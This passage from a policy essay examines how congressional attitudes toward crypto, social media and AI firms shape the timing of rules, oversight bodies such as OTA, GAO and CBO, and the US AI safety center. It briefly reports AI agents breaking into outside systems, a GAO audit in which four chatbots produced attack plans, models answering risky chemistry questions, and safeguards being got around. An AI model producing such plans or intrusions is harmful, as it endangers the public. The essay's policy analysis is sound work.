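Cryptocurrency is the best candidate for a cycle and the only case in which attitudes fully returned to where they started. Coffee's theory fits the second half of the cycle well, because a concentrated, wealthy industry regained its position after a crisis while the customers of failed exchanges stayed scattered. It fits the first half badly, because the crisis should have produced a reform law. Instead, the collapse of FTX ended the leading bill's chances, and the tougher enforcement came from an agency that had started before the collapse.

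The thermostat model explains one episode that Coffee's theory leaves out. When both chambers voted to cancel the SEC's accounting guidance in May 2024, strict policy had itself created demand for looser policy. A cycle requires this kind of link between phases. But much of the turn came from new committee chairs and a new head of the SEC. The speed of the change is also a problem for the delay model. Only 43 months passed between the friendly hearing of December 2021 and the stablecoin law of July 2025, so with k = 1 each of the six periods would last about seven months. Congress usually takes longer than that to correct anything.

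Congress's attitude toward AI has changed partly because power changed hands, as it did between Sam Altman's hearings in 2023 and 2025, and partly in reaction to particular events. The rush of proposals in September 2026 resembles mimicking, since each new proposal may have made action seem more likely. When the recess approached and congressional leaders showed no interest, action seemed less likely, and members had less reason to offer proposals. Cruz's argument that rules would make the United States lose its lead over China fits Downs's third stage.

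None of this amounts to a swing in attitude among the people concerned. However, regret over social media did make senators readier to welcome Altman in 2023, so hostility toward one industry helped produce a friendly reception for another. The four theories don't account for this connection because each covers one subject at a time.

### Why three cases are too few

A cycle has to repeat, and attitudes in Congress have returned to where they began for only one of these industries, cryptocurrency, and only once. That return could be the first round of a cycle or a recovery from a one-time shock.

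Chance alone could easily produce one such case. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress was equally likely to be friendly or hostile toward an industry in each of three successive phases. In two of the eight possible sequences, friendly-hostile-friendly and hostile-friendly-hostile, the attitude changes and then changes back. An industry would therefore show a return by luck a quarter of the time. With three industries, the chance that at least one would show a return is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58 percent.

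The evidence is weaker than three independent tosses would be. The histories overlap in time and share a president, several committee chairs and many of the same members, so one election can change all three. The cases are also famous partly because attitudes changed. An industry that Congress has treated the same way for thirty years would count against a cycle, but nobody writes its history as a story of swings. The people who set the boundaries between phases also already knew how each story went.

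Although Coffee's two reforms both concern finance, they have not settled his disagreement with Romano. A convincing test for technology would follow the same members of Congress across several industries and decades and check whether more scandals follow lenient periods than strict ones.

The change of Senate control in January 2027 will be a smaller test. If the Commerce Committee's hearings become harsher toward AI companies under a new chair, while Cruz and Cantwell each treat witnesses as they did in 2026, the change will have come from the election rather than from senators changing their minds. If Republicans who deferred to executives in September start pressing them, with no new scandal to explain it, the case for a real swing in attitudes will be stronger than it is now.

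## Whether changing attitudes produce poorly timed rules

Changes of attitude could do lasting damage even if they don't form a cycle. If Congress writes a law in one angry month or one friendly year and then doesn't revise it, the law may stay in force for decades. The first premise, that attitudes swing, holds clearly only for cryptocurrency. But a new committee chair or president can also change which bills pass and when, so the other premises need testing whatever causes the changes.

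### Too early, too late, too fast or never

A legislature acts too early when nobody yet knows what a technology will do to people, and it is then likely to regulate the wrong danger. It acts too late when companies and customers have formed their habits without a rule. In 2005, a law against automatically recommending videos to children would have cost the industry almost nothing. Today, such a law would require companies to rebuild products that most American teenagers use.

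When members act too fast, they skip hearings or ignore advice, and so miss problems that specialists already know about. This differs from acting at the wrong time, because the date may be fine.

Legislators may also never act, and a fair test has to include that outcome even though it leaves no rule to call poorly timed. Otherwise critics compare each flawed law with a perfect one that had no chance of passing.

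Nearly every old law looks badly timed to someone, so the test is whether the same lawmakers would have written the law differently at a better time. When a law's opponents win an election and repeal it, that shows only that they disagreed with it. A sponsor's regret is better evidence, as is a legislature's decision to rewrite its own law before anyone has had to obey it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

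David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is hard to decide when to regulate a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can control it easily but cannot foresee the effects that would justify control. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was cars, whose most serious problem, a British royal commission thought in the 1900s, was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood smog and traffic deaths, whole cities depended on cars.

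Collingridge expected forecasts to fail, so he wanted decision makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs they had been wrong. He did not conclude that governments should always act early or always wait.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose lawmakers can adopt one rule for a new product, t years after its launch. The less they know, the more flaws the rule has. These flaws do 10 × 2^(−t) units of harm, so each year of learning halves the harm. Meanwhile, each year without a rule does 2 units of harm to the public.

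total cost = 10 × 2^(−t) + 2t

| Year of adoption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ignorance | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 8.63 | 10.31 |
| Total if the rule is easy to revise | 5 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6.63 | 8.31 | 10.16 |

The total is lowest in year 2, at 6.5. Waiting until year 5 is slightly worse than acting blindly on the first day. The last row assumes that lawmakers can easily revise the rule, so they correct flaws sooner and the cost of ignorance is halved. The best time to act is then year 1, when the total is 4.5.

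If lawmakers' attitudes determine when they act, they ignore both costs. The cost of waiting builds up while members are deferential, and they hurry once they turn hostile. If they act in year 2, the best date, but use only what people knew at launch, the total cost is 10 + 4 = 14, which is worse than any total in the table.

The example assumes that AI stays the same while lawmakers learn about it, but AI may change too quickly for that. If each new generation of models makes last year's lessons useless, the cost of ignorance stays at 10, the total becomes 10 + 2t, and the total is lowest if Congress acts immediately. Waiting then gains nothing. People usually argue that AI moves too fast to regulate as a reason for Congress to wait, but the argument better supports writing rules that are easy to change.

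The debate in Washington includes the same disagreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opponents of new rules argue that agencies can apply existing laws for now, and that early rules would burden small companies most. It also quotes Florence G'sell of Stanford, who thinks regulation could backfire but governments cannot wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late.

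### How often attitudes become law

Members of Congress introduce many AI bills and pass very few. The table combines counts from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* and, for the states, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

| Legislature and period | AI bills introduced | Enacted | Counted by |
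|---|---|---|---|
| 117th Congress, 2021–2022 | 235 | 6 | Congressional Research Service |
| 118th Congress, 2023–2024 | more than 150 | 0 | Brennan Center |
| 119th Congress, to about February 2026 | 145 | 1 | Legis1 |
| All states, 2024 | 635 | 99 | MultiState |
| All states, 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | MultiState |

These counts are not strictly comparable. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tracks only certain kinds of bill, such as those that would restrict, test or label AI, so it misses AI provisions inside larger acts. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 AI bills between 2017 and May 2025, and that nearly half of them were provisions in spending or defense acts. None banned a use of AI or gave an agency broad power over it.

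Congress passes a defense act every year, whatever members think of technology executives. Tech Policy Press reported that the 2026 act included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

Congress's attention to AI has grown much faster than its lawmaking on the subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counted 18 witnesses at AI hearings in Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the year Congress warmly received Sam Altman. None of the bills that the Brennan Center tracked in the 2023–2024 Congress became law.

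Concern was even higher in the summer and fall of 2026, with the same result. The law firm Steptoe's selective tracker (2026) listed one enacted law as of August 3, the Take It Down Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would have required outside audits of advanced AI developers. By the end of September, the Senate's safety talks had stalled. The only measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

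Some crises lead to major laws. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, many of them children, and the next year Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe. Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act. But people remember these cases because a law followed, and other crises had different results. The Cambridge Analytica scandal led to no general privacy law, and the collapse of FTX helped to stop a bill. After hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, Congress made it free to freeze a credit file but did not pass a general data-security law.

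Attitudes become policy much faster in the executive branch. Biden's 2023 order on AI directed over 50 agencies to take more than 100 actions and required developers of certain powerful models to report on their training and testing. Those requirements ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration also issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips and some AI models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

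The second premise, that swings in attitude shape law, is therefore largely true of presidents and the agencies they control. In Congress, attitudes help determine which bills get a hearing and which die, but hostility toward technology leaders seldom produces a statute unless the parties already agree on a remedy.

### Laws written after scandals

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is one of the clearest cases in which anger at executives produced a statute. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. At a hearing in February, Senator Peter Fitzgerald compared its former chairman, Kenneth Lay, to the swindler Charles Ponzi. In April the House passed a fairly mild accounting bill by 334 to 90. In late June the telephone company WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by nearly $4 billion. Three weeks later the Senate passed a stricter bill by 97 to 0.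 Most of that bill survived in the final law, which only three members of Congress voted against.

The law created a board to supervise auditors. It stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. It also made managers and outside auditors report each year on a company's financial controls, the checks that catch errors and theft.

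In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Roberta Romano criticized the law by comparing its main governance provisions with the studies available when Congress wrote it. For example, most of about two dozen studies of consulting by auditors had found no sign that it made audits worse. Reformers had wanted several of the provisions for years, and in Romano's account they attached them to an emergency bill that members barely debated. If that is right, Congress acted too fast, since members could have consulted the research in 2002.

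Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Roberta Romano, in criticizing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, had read the evidence one-sidedly. They argued that Congress had not acted blindly, since the Senate Banking Committee had held ten hearings with experts. In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research and could not establish whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs.

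The rule on financial controls was the most expensive part. The SEC had expected it to cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the full first-year cost at more than $4 million for a large company. Regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007, and in 2010 Congress exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's report. Representative Michael Oxley, who co-wrote the law, said in 2007 that he and his co-author would have written it differently, but that "it was not normal times". He particularly wanted more flexibility for smaller companies.

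The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has a similar weakness, but haste is a poor explanation for it, because Congress took almost two years after the 2008 crash to pass the law. The act put every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Barney Frank, its House author, later said this threshold was too low, although at the time he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which would benefit from a higher threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, with the votes of 16 Senate Democrats.

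Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors and the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. Other observers doubt the old rules would have caught the problem, a large bet on low interest rates. At the least, Congress can mistime loosening a rule as well as adopting one.

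FOSTA-SESTA, which removed part of Section 230's protection in 2018, is a stronger example of legislators ignoring information available to them. The law made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The Justice Department supported the bill's aims but warned Congress in writing that one version would make some traffickers harder to prosecute. The Senate still passed it 97 to 2, with Ron Wyden and Rand Paul opposed. Days before Trump signed it, federal agents used existing laws to shut down Backpage, the site that had inspired the bill.

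In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that prosecutors had charged the new crime once in three years. Justice Department officials told the GAO that the law was still fairly new and that older laws worked well. No court had awarded damages under the new crime's provision for victims. The GAO also found that investigations had become harder as sites moved abroad and sellers moved to social media, partly because of the Backpage seizure.

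Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online for *Erased* (2020). About 72 percent said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be representative, and the survey cannot separate the effects of the law from those of Backpage's closure. But losing such sites could plausibly have caused these harms, because workers had used them to screen clients and avoid working on the street.

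FOSTA-SESTA also lets trafficking victims sue websites under an older federal law. The GAO's count of uses of the new crime doesn't include those lawsuits, which have had mixed results. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the trafficking law.

Congress spent about a year on the law, after a long Senate investigation of Backpage. Members voted for the bill despite the warnings, so they might well have done the same in a calmer year. But hostility toward the large platforms after the 2016 election probably made it easier to pass, since Facebook and others dropped their opposition in late 2017.

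These three laws can't show that laws written in anger are worse than others without a comparison to laws written calmly. One obvious law to compare is the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which also turned out badly. Congress put it into a spending bill in December 2000, when it admired the financial industry. The act kept most private trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, free from regulation. Dodd-Frank later reversed much of the act, and in 2011 the majority of the commission that investigated the financial crisis called the act a key turning point on the way to the crash.

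The third premise therefore has some support. Sarbanes-Oxley contains at least one costly provision that its author regretted, and deference made derivatives law worse. But the board that supervises auditors has lasted, and Congress has kept most of both financial laws. Both authors regretted a threshold, the sort of detail a regulator could have set and later adjusted.

### AI laws that changed before they applied

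Legislators have already had to revise several AI laws. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, was proposed in April 2021, when most AI products did one job. The drafters sorted systems by their use, so a program that ranked job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and could do both jobs and many others. Negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose models and argued over them until the final talks in December 2023. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its obligations were to begin in stages.

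The duties for high-risk AI systems did not begin on August 2, 2026, as scheduled, because EU governments gave final approval on June 29 to a regulation postponing them. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, carried their announcement as *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
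| High-risk AI built into products | August 2, 2026 in the governments' account | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six-month grace period in the proposal | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |

The law firm Cooley notes that the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the official reason for the delay was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. The legislators had mistimed the rule by setting a date that depended on work they did not control. But politics had also changed, and the governments' announcement presents the regulation as part of a drive to cut burdens on business and make Europe more competitive.

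Negotiators added the act's duties for general-purpose models late and under pressure, but those duties started on schedule on August 2, 2025, while the duties officials had been preparing since 2021 were delayed. The drafters of the late additions had the advantage of seeing the products they were regulating. Speed alone therefore does not explain which parts of the act went wrong.

Colorado's law is a clearer example of haste. Legislators introduced it in April 2024 and passed it in less than a month. It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education, and imposed a duty of care on developers and users of these systems to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and asked legislators to fix it before it took effect.

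Colorado lawmakers could not agree on how to change the state's AI law. The 2025 regular session ended without a deal, and a special session produced only a delay (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The bill that Governor Polis signed on August 28, 2025, moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). A working group then brought legislators together with the offices of the governor and the attorney general. Meanwhile, opponents challenged the law in federal court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

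On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that starts on January 1, 2027, so the original act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new act still covers AI in important decisions but drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), which mentions scrutiny from both the governor and the federal government. The same governor signed the law, the delay and the replacement, so Colorado's case meets the "same lawmakers" test better than that of any other AI law. But two years of pressure from industry and the Trump administration also affected the result. Legislators may have learned that the duty of care was unworkable, or they may simply have been unable to keep it.

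California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and whose training exceeded a set amount of computing power. It would also have let the state attorney general sue over mass casualties or major cyberattacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

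Supporters of the veto can cite this as an example of good timing, since California waited a year, consulted experts and passed a law that has not needed fixing. But the law is weaker than SB 1047 because it lacks that bill's broad duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, members of Congress proposed duties to take reasonable steps against major harm and a compulsory "kill switch". Both ideas were in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Nobody can show that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusions, but anyone who considers it premature has to explain why Congress was considering its main ideas two years later.

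The fourth premise, that AI is exposed to the same process, is only partly right. AI rules are clearly at risk of bad timing, but the EU and Colorado did not write their laws in anger at AI executives, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while Altman and others were still fairly popular. The timing problems arose because the technology changed during drafting, standards arrived late, and governments began to worry more about economic competition. That growing worry about competition resembles a swing toward deference. The premise has not yet been tested in federal law, because Congress has not passed a general AI safety law.

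### Whether Congress could wait for a better moment

All this assumes that lawmakers can choose when to act, and the political scientist John Kingdon gave good reasons to doubt it. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and other specialists in health and transportation. He described three largely separate processes: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions change through elections and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when the three briefly come together, often because someone with a ready proposal connects it to a problem that has just become urgent. Windows close quickly, and advocates may wait years for the next one.

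Suppose that, in the cost example, Congress can act only in years 0 and 6. The best date, year 2, is then unavailable. Acting at once costs 10, and waiting until year 6 costs about 0.2 + 12 = 12.2, so the premature law is the better choice. If lawmakers can easily revise the law, acting at once costs 5 and waiting costs about 12.1.

Kingdon's theory also suggests why some crisis laws turn out well. Reformers had been trying to pass a new drug law since 1933, four years before the poisonous medicine, so the text Congress passed in 1938 had been through years of argument. Members can act quickly and carefully if someone has done the work beforehand. Romano would answer that Sarbanes-Oxley also used old proposals, and that these were not good just because they were ready. Preparation helps only if people test the proposals before a crisis.

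The usual failure in technology policy is that Congress passes nothing. After eight years of hostile hearings, it still had not passed a general law on children's safety online, and by August 2026 neither chamber's committees had approved a comprehensive federal framework for AI, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). Urging legislators to distrust their own sense of urgency could make this worse, because calls for patience help anyone who wants no law at all. Ted Cruz warned against legislating "hastily" when he blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill in September.

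Delay often helps the industry too. Companies grow richer while they wait, their products become harder to change, and they have time to lobby. After two years of postponement, Colorado ended up with a law without a duty of care. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in 2017–2018 to 37 percent in 2025, so members who take longer to learn will learn more of what they know from companies. Crypto firms were one exception. They wanted a federal law and complained about every year without one, because the alternative was lawsuits from the SEC.

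Defenders of quick action add that legislators can repair a flawed law later. Congress eased Sarbanes-Oxley's burden on small companies, and Europe and Colorado revised their AI rules before the revised duties took effect. But Congress has not amended FOSTA-SESTA. A bill Democrats proposed in 2019 would only have required a study of its effects on sex workers, and it did not pass. Coffee's sine curve arises because banks and listed companies can pay lobbyists for years to get a rule corrected, which sex workers cannot do.

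For AI, this means that a rule that is too weak is harder to correct than one that is needlessly burdensome. Frontier developers have the money and access to get a burdensome rule changed. The people who would benefit from a stronger rule are mostly unaware of the weak one, and they may have to wait for an accident before Congress looks at the subject again.

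## Keeping expertise in government between crises

For Congress to have tested proposals ready when a policy window opens, someone has to study the technology in the years when there is little pressure to pass a law. Congressional offices rarely have such a person. An aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects and may leave for a better-paid job within a few years.

An invented example shows how a lack of technical expertise could produce both deference and hostility. A developer tells a senator's aide that its new model refuses dangerous requests, and offers a clear summary and a call with an engineer. Nobody in the office can check the claim, so the senator repeats it at a hearing. A year later, criminals get around the safeguards, and reporters want a comment by evening. The office no longer trusts the company's account but has no other source of information. The senator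 can't say which safeguard failed or which rule would have helped, but can still say that the chief executive should be ashamed, because that requires no technical knowledge.

### Whether thin staffing explains the attitudes

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works largely as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give friendly legislators research and drafting that the legislators' own offices can't afford. If so, legislators with fewer staff should rely on lobbyists more. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez tested this in 2014 by comparing American states. Legislatures whose members had less time and less staff support were more likely to adopt model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings companies and conservative legislators together. States differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

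House committees cut their staff from about 2,150 people in 1993 to about 1,250 in 1995, after Republicans took control and kept a promise to shrink them. The numbers had not recovered two decades later. Lee Drutman calculated in 2015 that corporations reported spending about $2.6 billion a year on lobbying, while the House and Senate together cost about $2 billion to run. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, 83 percent of senior staff said it was very important that staff have adequate knowledge and skills, but 15 percent were very satisfied that they did. Respondents who wanted more colleagues had a reason to answer this way, however.

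Staff numbers don't fully explain how Congress treats technology leaders. The House had roughly as many committee staff when it confronted Mark Zuckerberg with his own emails at a 2020 antitrust hearing as when it praised crypto executives in 2021. But before the antitrust hearing, a few staff members had spent a year on one subject and collected more than a million documents. Members also choose whom to listen to, and the research on hearing witnesses found that partisan incentives influenced that choice most.

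Nobody has tested whether thin staffing makes members of Congress angrier after a scandal, but it probably makes their anger less useful. A well-briefed senator can still grandstand, which voters appear to reward, but can also ask good questions.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has already tried creating its own source of technical advice. In the late 1960s, it depended on the executive branch for technical advice about projects that branch wanted, such as a supersonic airliner. In 1972, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to inform legislators early about the possible benefits and harms of new technologies.

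A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The chair of any congressional committee could ask for a study, including on behalf of the ranking member. OTA's staff then wrote a proposal, and the board voted on whether to pay for it. A small team recruited an advisory panel that deliberately mixed companies, their critics and independent scientists. The panel gave advice but did not have to agree with the result. After the team gathered evidence, dozens of outside reviewers read the draft, and the board voted on whether to release it. A full study took one to two years and ended with a list of options and their likely effects, without recommending any of them.

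The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 studies and shorter papers. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Carter judged a near-perfect shield so unlikely that nobody should base policy on it. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA instead sent it to outside experts, who supported it, and OTA left it in print.

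OTA shifted between serving congressional committees and setting its own agenda. Its first director kept close to the committees and avoided controversy. His successor, Russell Peterson, drew up OTA's own list of priorities, hoping to shape national policy, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*. This moved the office closer to providing early warning but further from what committees had asked for. Later directors went back to serving the committees.

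Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, beginning with Congress's own. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) then had 143 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat, records Senate Republicans' argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Some Republicans also remembered the missile paper. The House voted narrowly to keep a smaller OTA after Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, argued for it, but the Senate refused. The office closed on September 29, 1995.

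The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* argues against the Senate's reasoning. The research service answered legislators' questions quickly and the General Accounting Office evaluated existing programs, while OTA did longer, more technical work that neither did. That is fair, but it also helps to explain why so few members fought for OTA, which worked slowly and for committees. Most of the 73 House Republicans who arrived in January 1995 had presumably never used one of its reports.

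Congress stopped paying for OTA but never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. *Technology Assessment in Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) describes proposals to do so in 2003 and 2004, among other schemes. The most serious attempt came in 2019, when the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for a restart and the Republican Thom Tillis was among the sponsors of a bipartisan bill to modernize the office. But Congress had also commissioned advice from the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening existing agencies and adding a science adviser. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, explains that the academy did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had been building a similar capacity elsewhere since 2002. The final spending law left out the $6 million.

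### The agencies Congress kept

Congress had been building that capacity at the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It has more than 3,000 staff and a budget of about $800 million. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end that term early. Sargent counted 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

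The team is assessing how attackers and defenders use AI in cybersecurity. It began this work in May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a register kept by EPTA, a network of technology assessment offices. That was before the summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems.

A GAO investigation shows what a standing body can add. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse AI products that anyone can buy. In an investigation that ran from December 2025 to October 2026, its auditors secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO reported on November 18 that all four had produced plans for an attack on request. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security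 Committee from January, promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

A senator from the minority party initiated the audit, which was under way nine months before AI safety became a campaign subject in September. Senators will also have a 61-page report, with the companies' replies, which makes scrutiny easier. But Hassan can call the hearing only because her party won the election. Some of the findings may describe products no longer on sale, because the testing took place in the spring and AI companies often change their models and safeguards within months.

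The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has about 600 staff, who answer questions from members of both parties in confidence and write background reports without recommending policies. Most of its work summarizes what others have found. It can tell a senator what companies and critics say about a model, but it doesn't test models. It is also less protected from political pressure than GAO, because its director is appointed by the librarian of Congress, whom Donald Trump dismissed in May 2025.

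The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the best evidence that an expert body can outlast changes in political mood. Congress created it in 1974, during a fight with Nixon over spending, to avoid relying on the White House's figures. CBO has about 275 staff and a budget of about $70 million. House and Senate leaders appoint its director to a four-year term. Like OTA, it does not recommend policies.

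Both parties attack the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) estimates but also rely on them. In 2025 CBO estimated that the Republicans' main tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republicans disputed this, and the Senate's budget chair chose a different starting point that made extending existing tax cuts look free. Republicans still asked CBO to calculate the law's effect from that starting point. Democrats quoted the $3.4 trillion figure, as Republicans had quoted CBO against Democratic bills.

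CBO has outlived OTA partly because Congress needs its work at a fixed point in the legislative process. The law requires an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and the procedure for passing budget bills without a filibuster depends on cost figures. No bill had to wait for an OTA study, so closing OTA did not interrupt legislation. Congress could similarly require a short technical assessment of every AI bill that leaves committee, but this would give opponents another way to delay bills. Estimates of how dangerous a model is would also be harder to compare than costs, which are measured in dollars.

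### The American AI institute

The executive branch built its own source of expertise on AI under Joe Biden. His executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defense, which critics thought stretched the law.

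Two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would work on tests and guidelines at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

The institute survived when Trump revoked the order and its reporting rules in January 2025, because its existence didn't depend on the order's text. Its first director left in February, and in June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and serve as industry's main contact in government. Its voluntary agreements continued, and in September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists the center's aims, including wider adoption of American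 AI, tracking competition with China and secure deployment. Secure deployment is the closest to the institute's original purpose.

During 2026 the center took on more work but became less independent. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the center test new models before release. A week later the details were gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June the administration reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), which relayed American press reports.

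It also lost two directors between April and July. The administration hired one in April and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The head of NIST has filled in since. In the fall, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the body got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

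ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in November, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more money and influence. Both could happen. If the center had more money but nobody outside government saw its results, it would help the president's advisers but leave Congress as dependent on the companies as before.

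The center still does useful work. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, published the first benchmark from the partnership it began with the center in February 2025. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognized as risky, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do alone.

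The government's arrangements for testing new models before release are harder to assess. In August officials finished the detailed framework for the voluntary 30-day reviews in Trump's June order, but they had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner (2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The administration then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Senators therefore cannot judge whether voluntary testing is working, a question they argued about in September.

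Congress has been more supportive of the center than the White House has. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write it into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, up from the $10 million at most that Congress provided for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called even $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until members had a better idea of the cost. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop a president from replacing directors or burying reports unless it restricted those actions too.

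### The British AI institute

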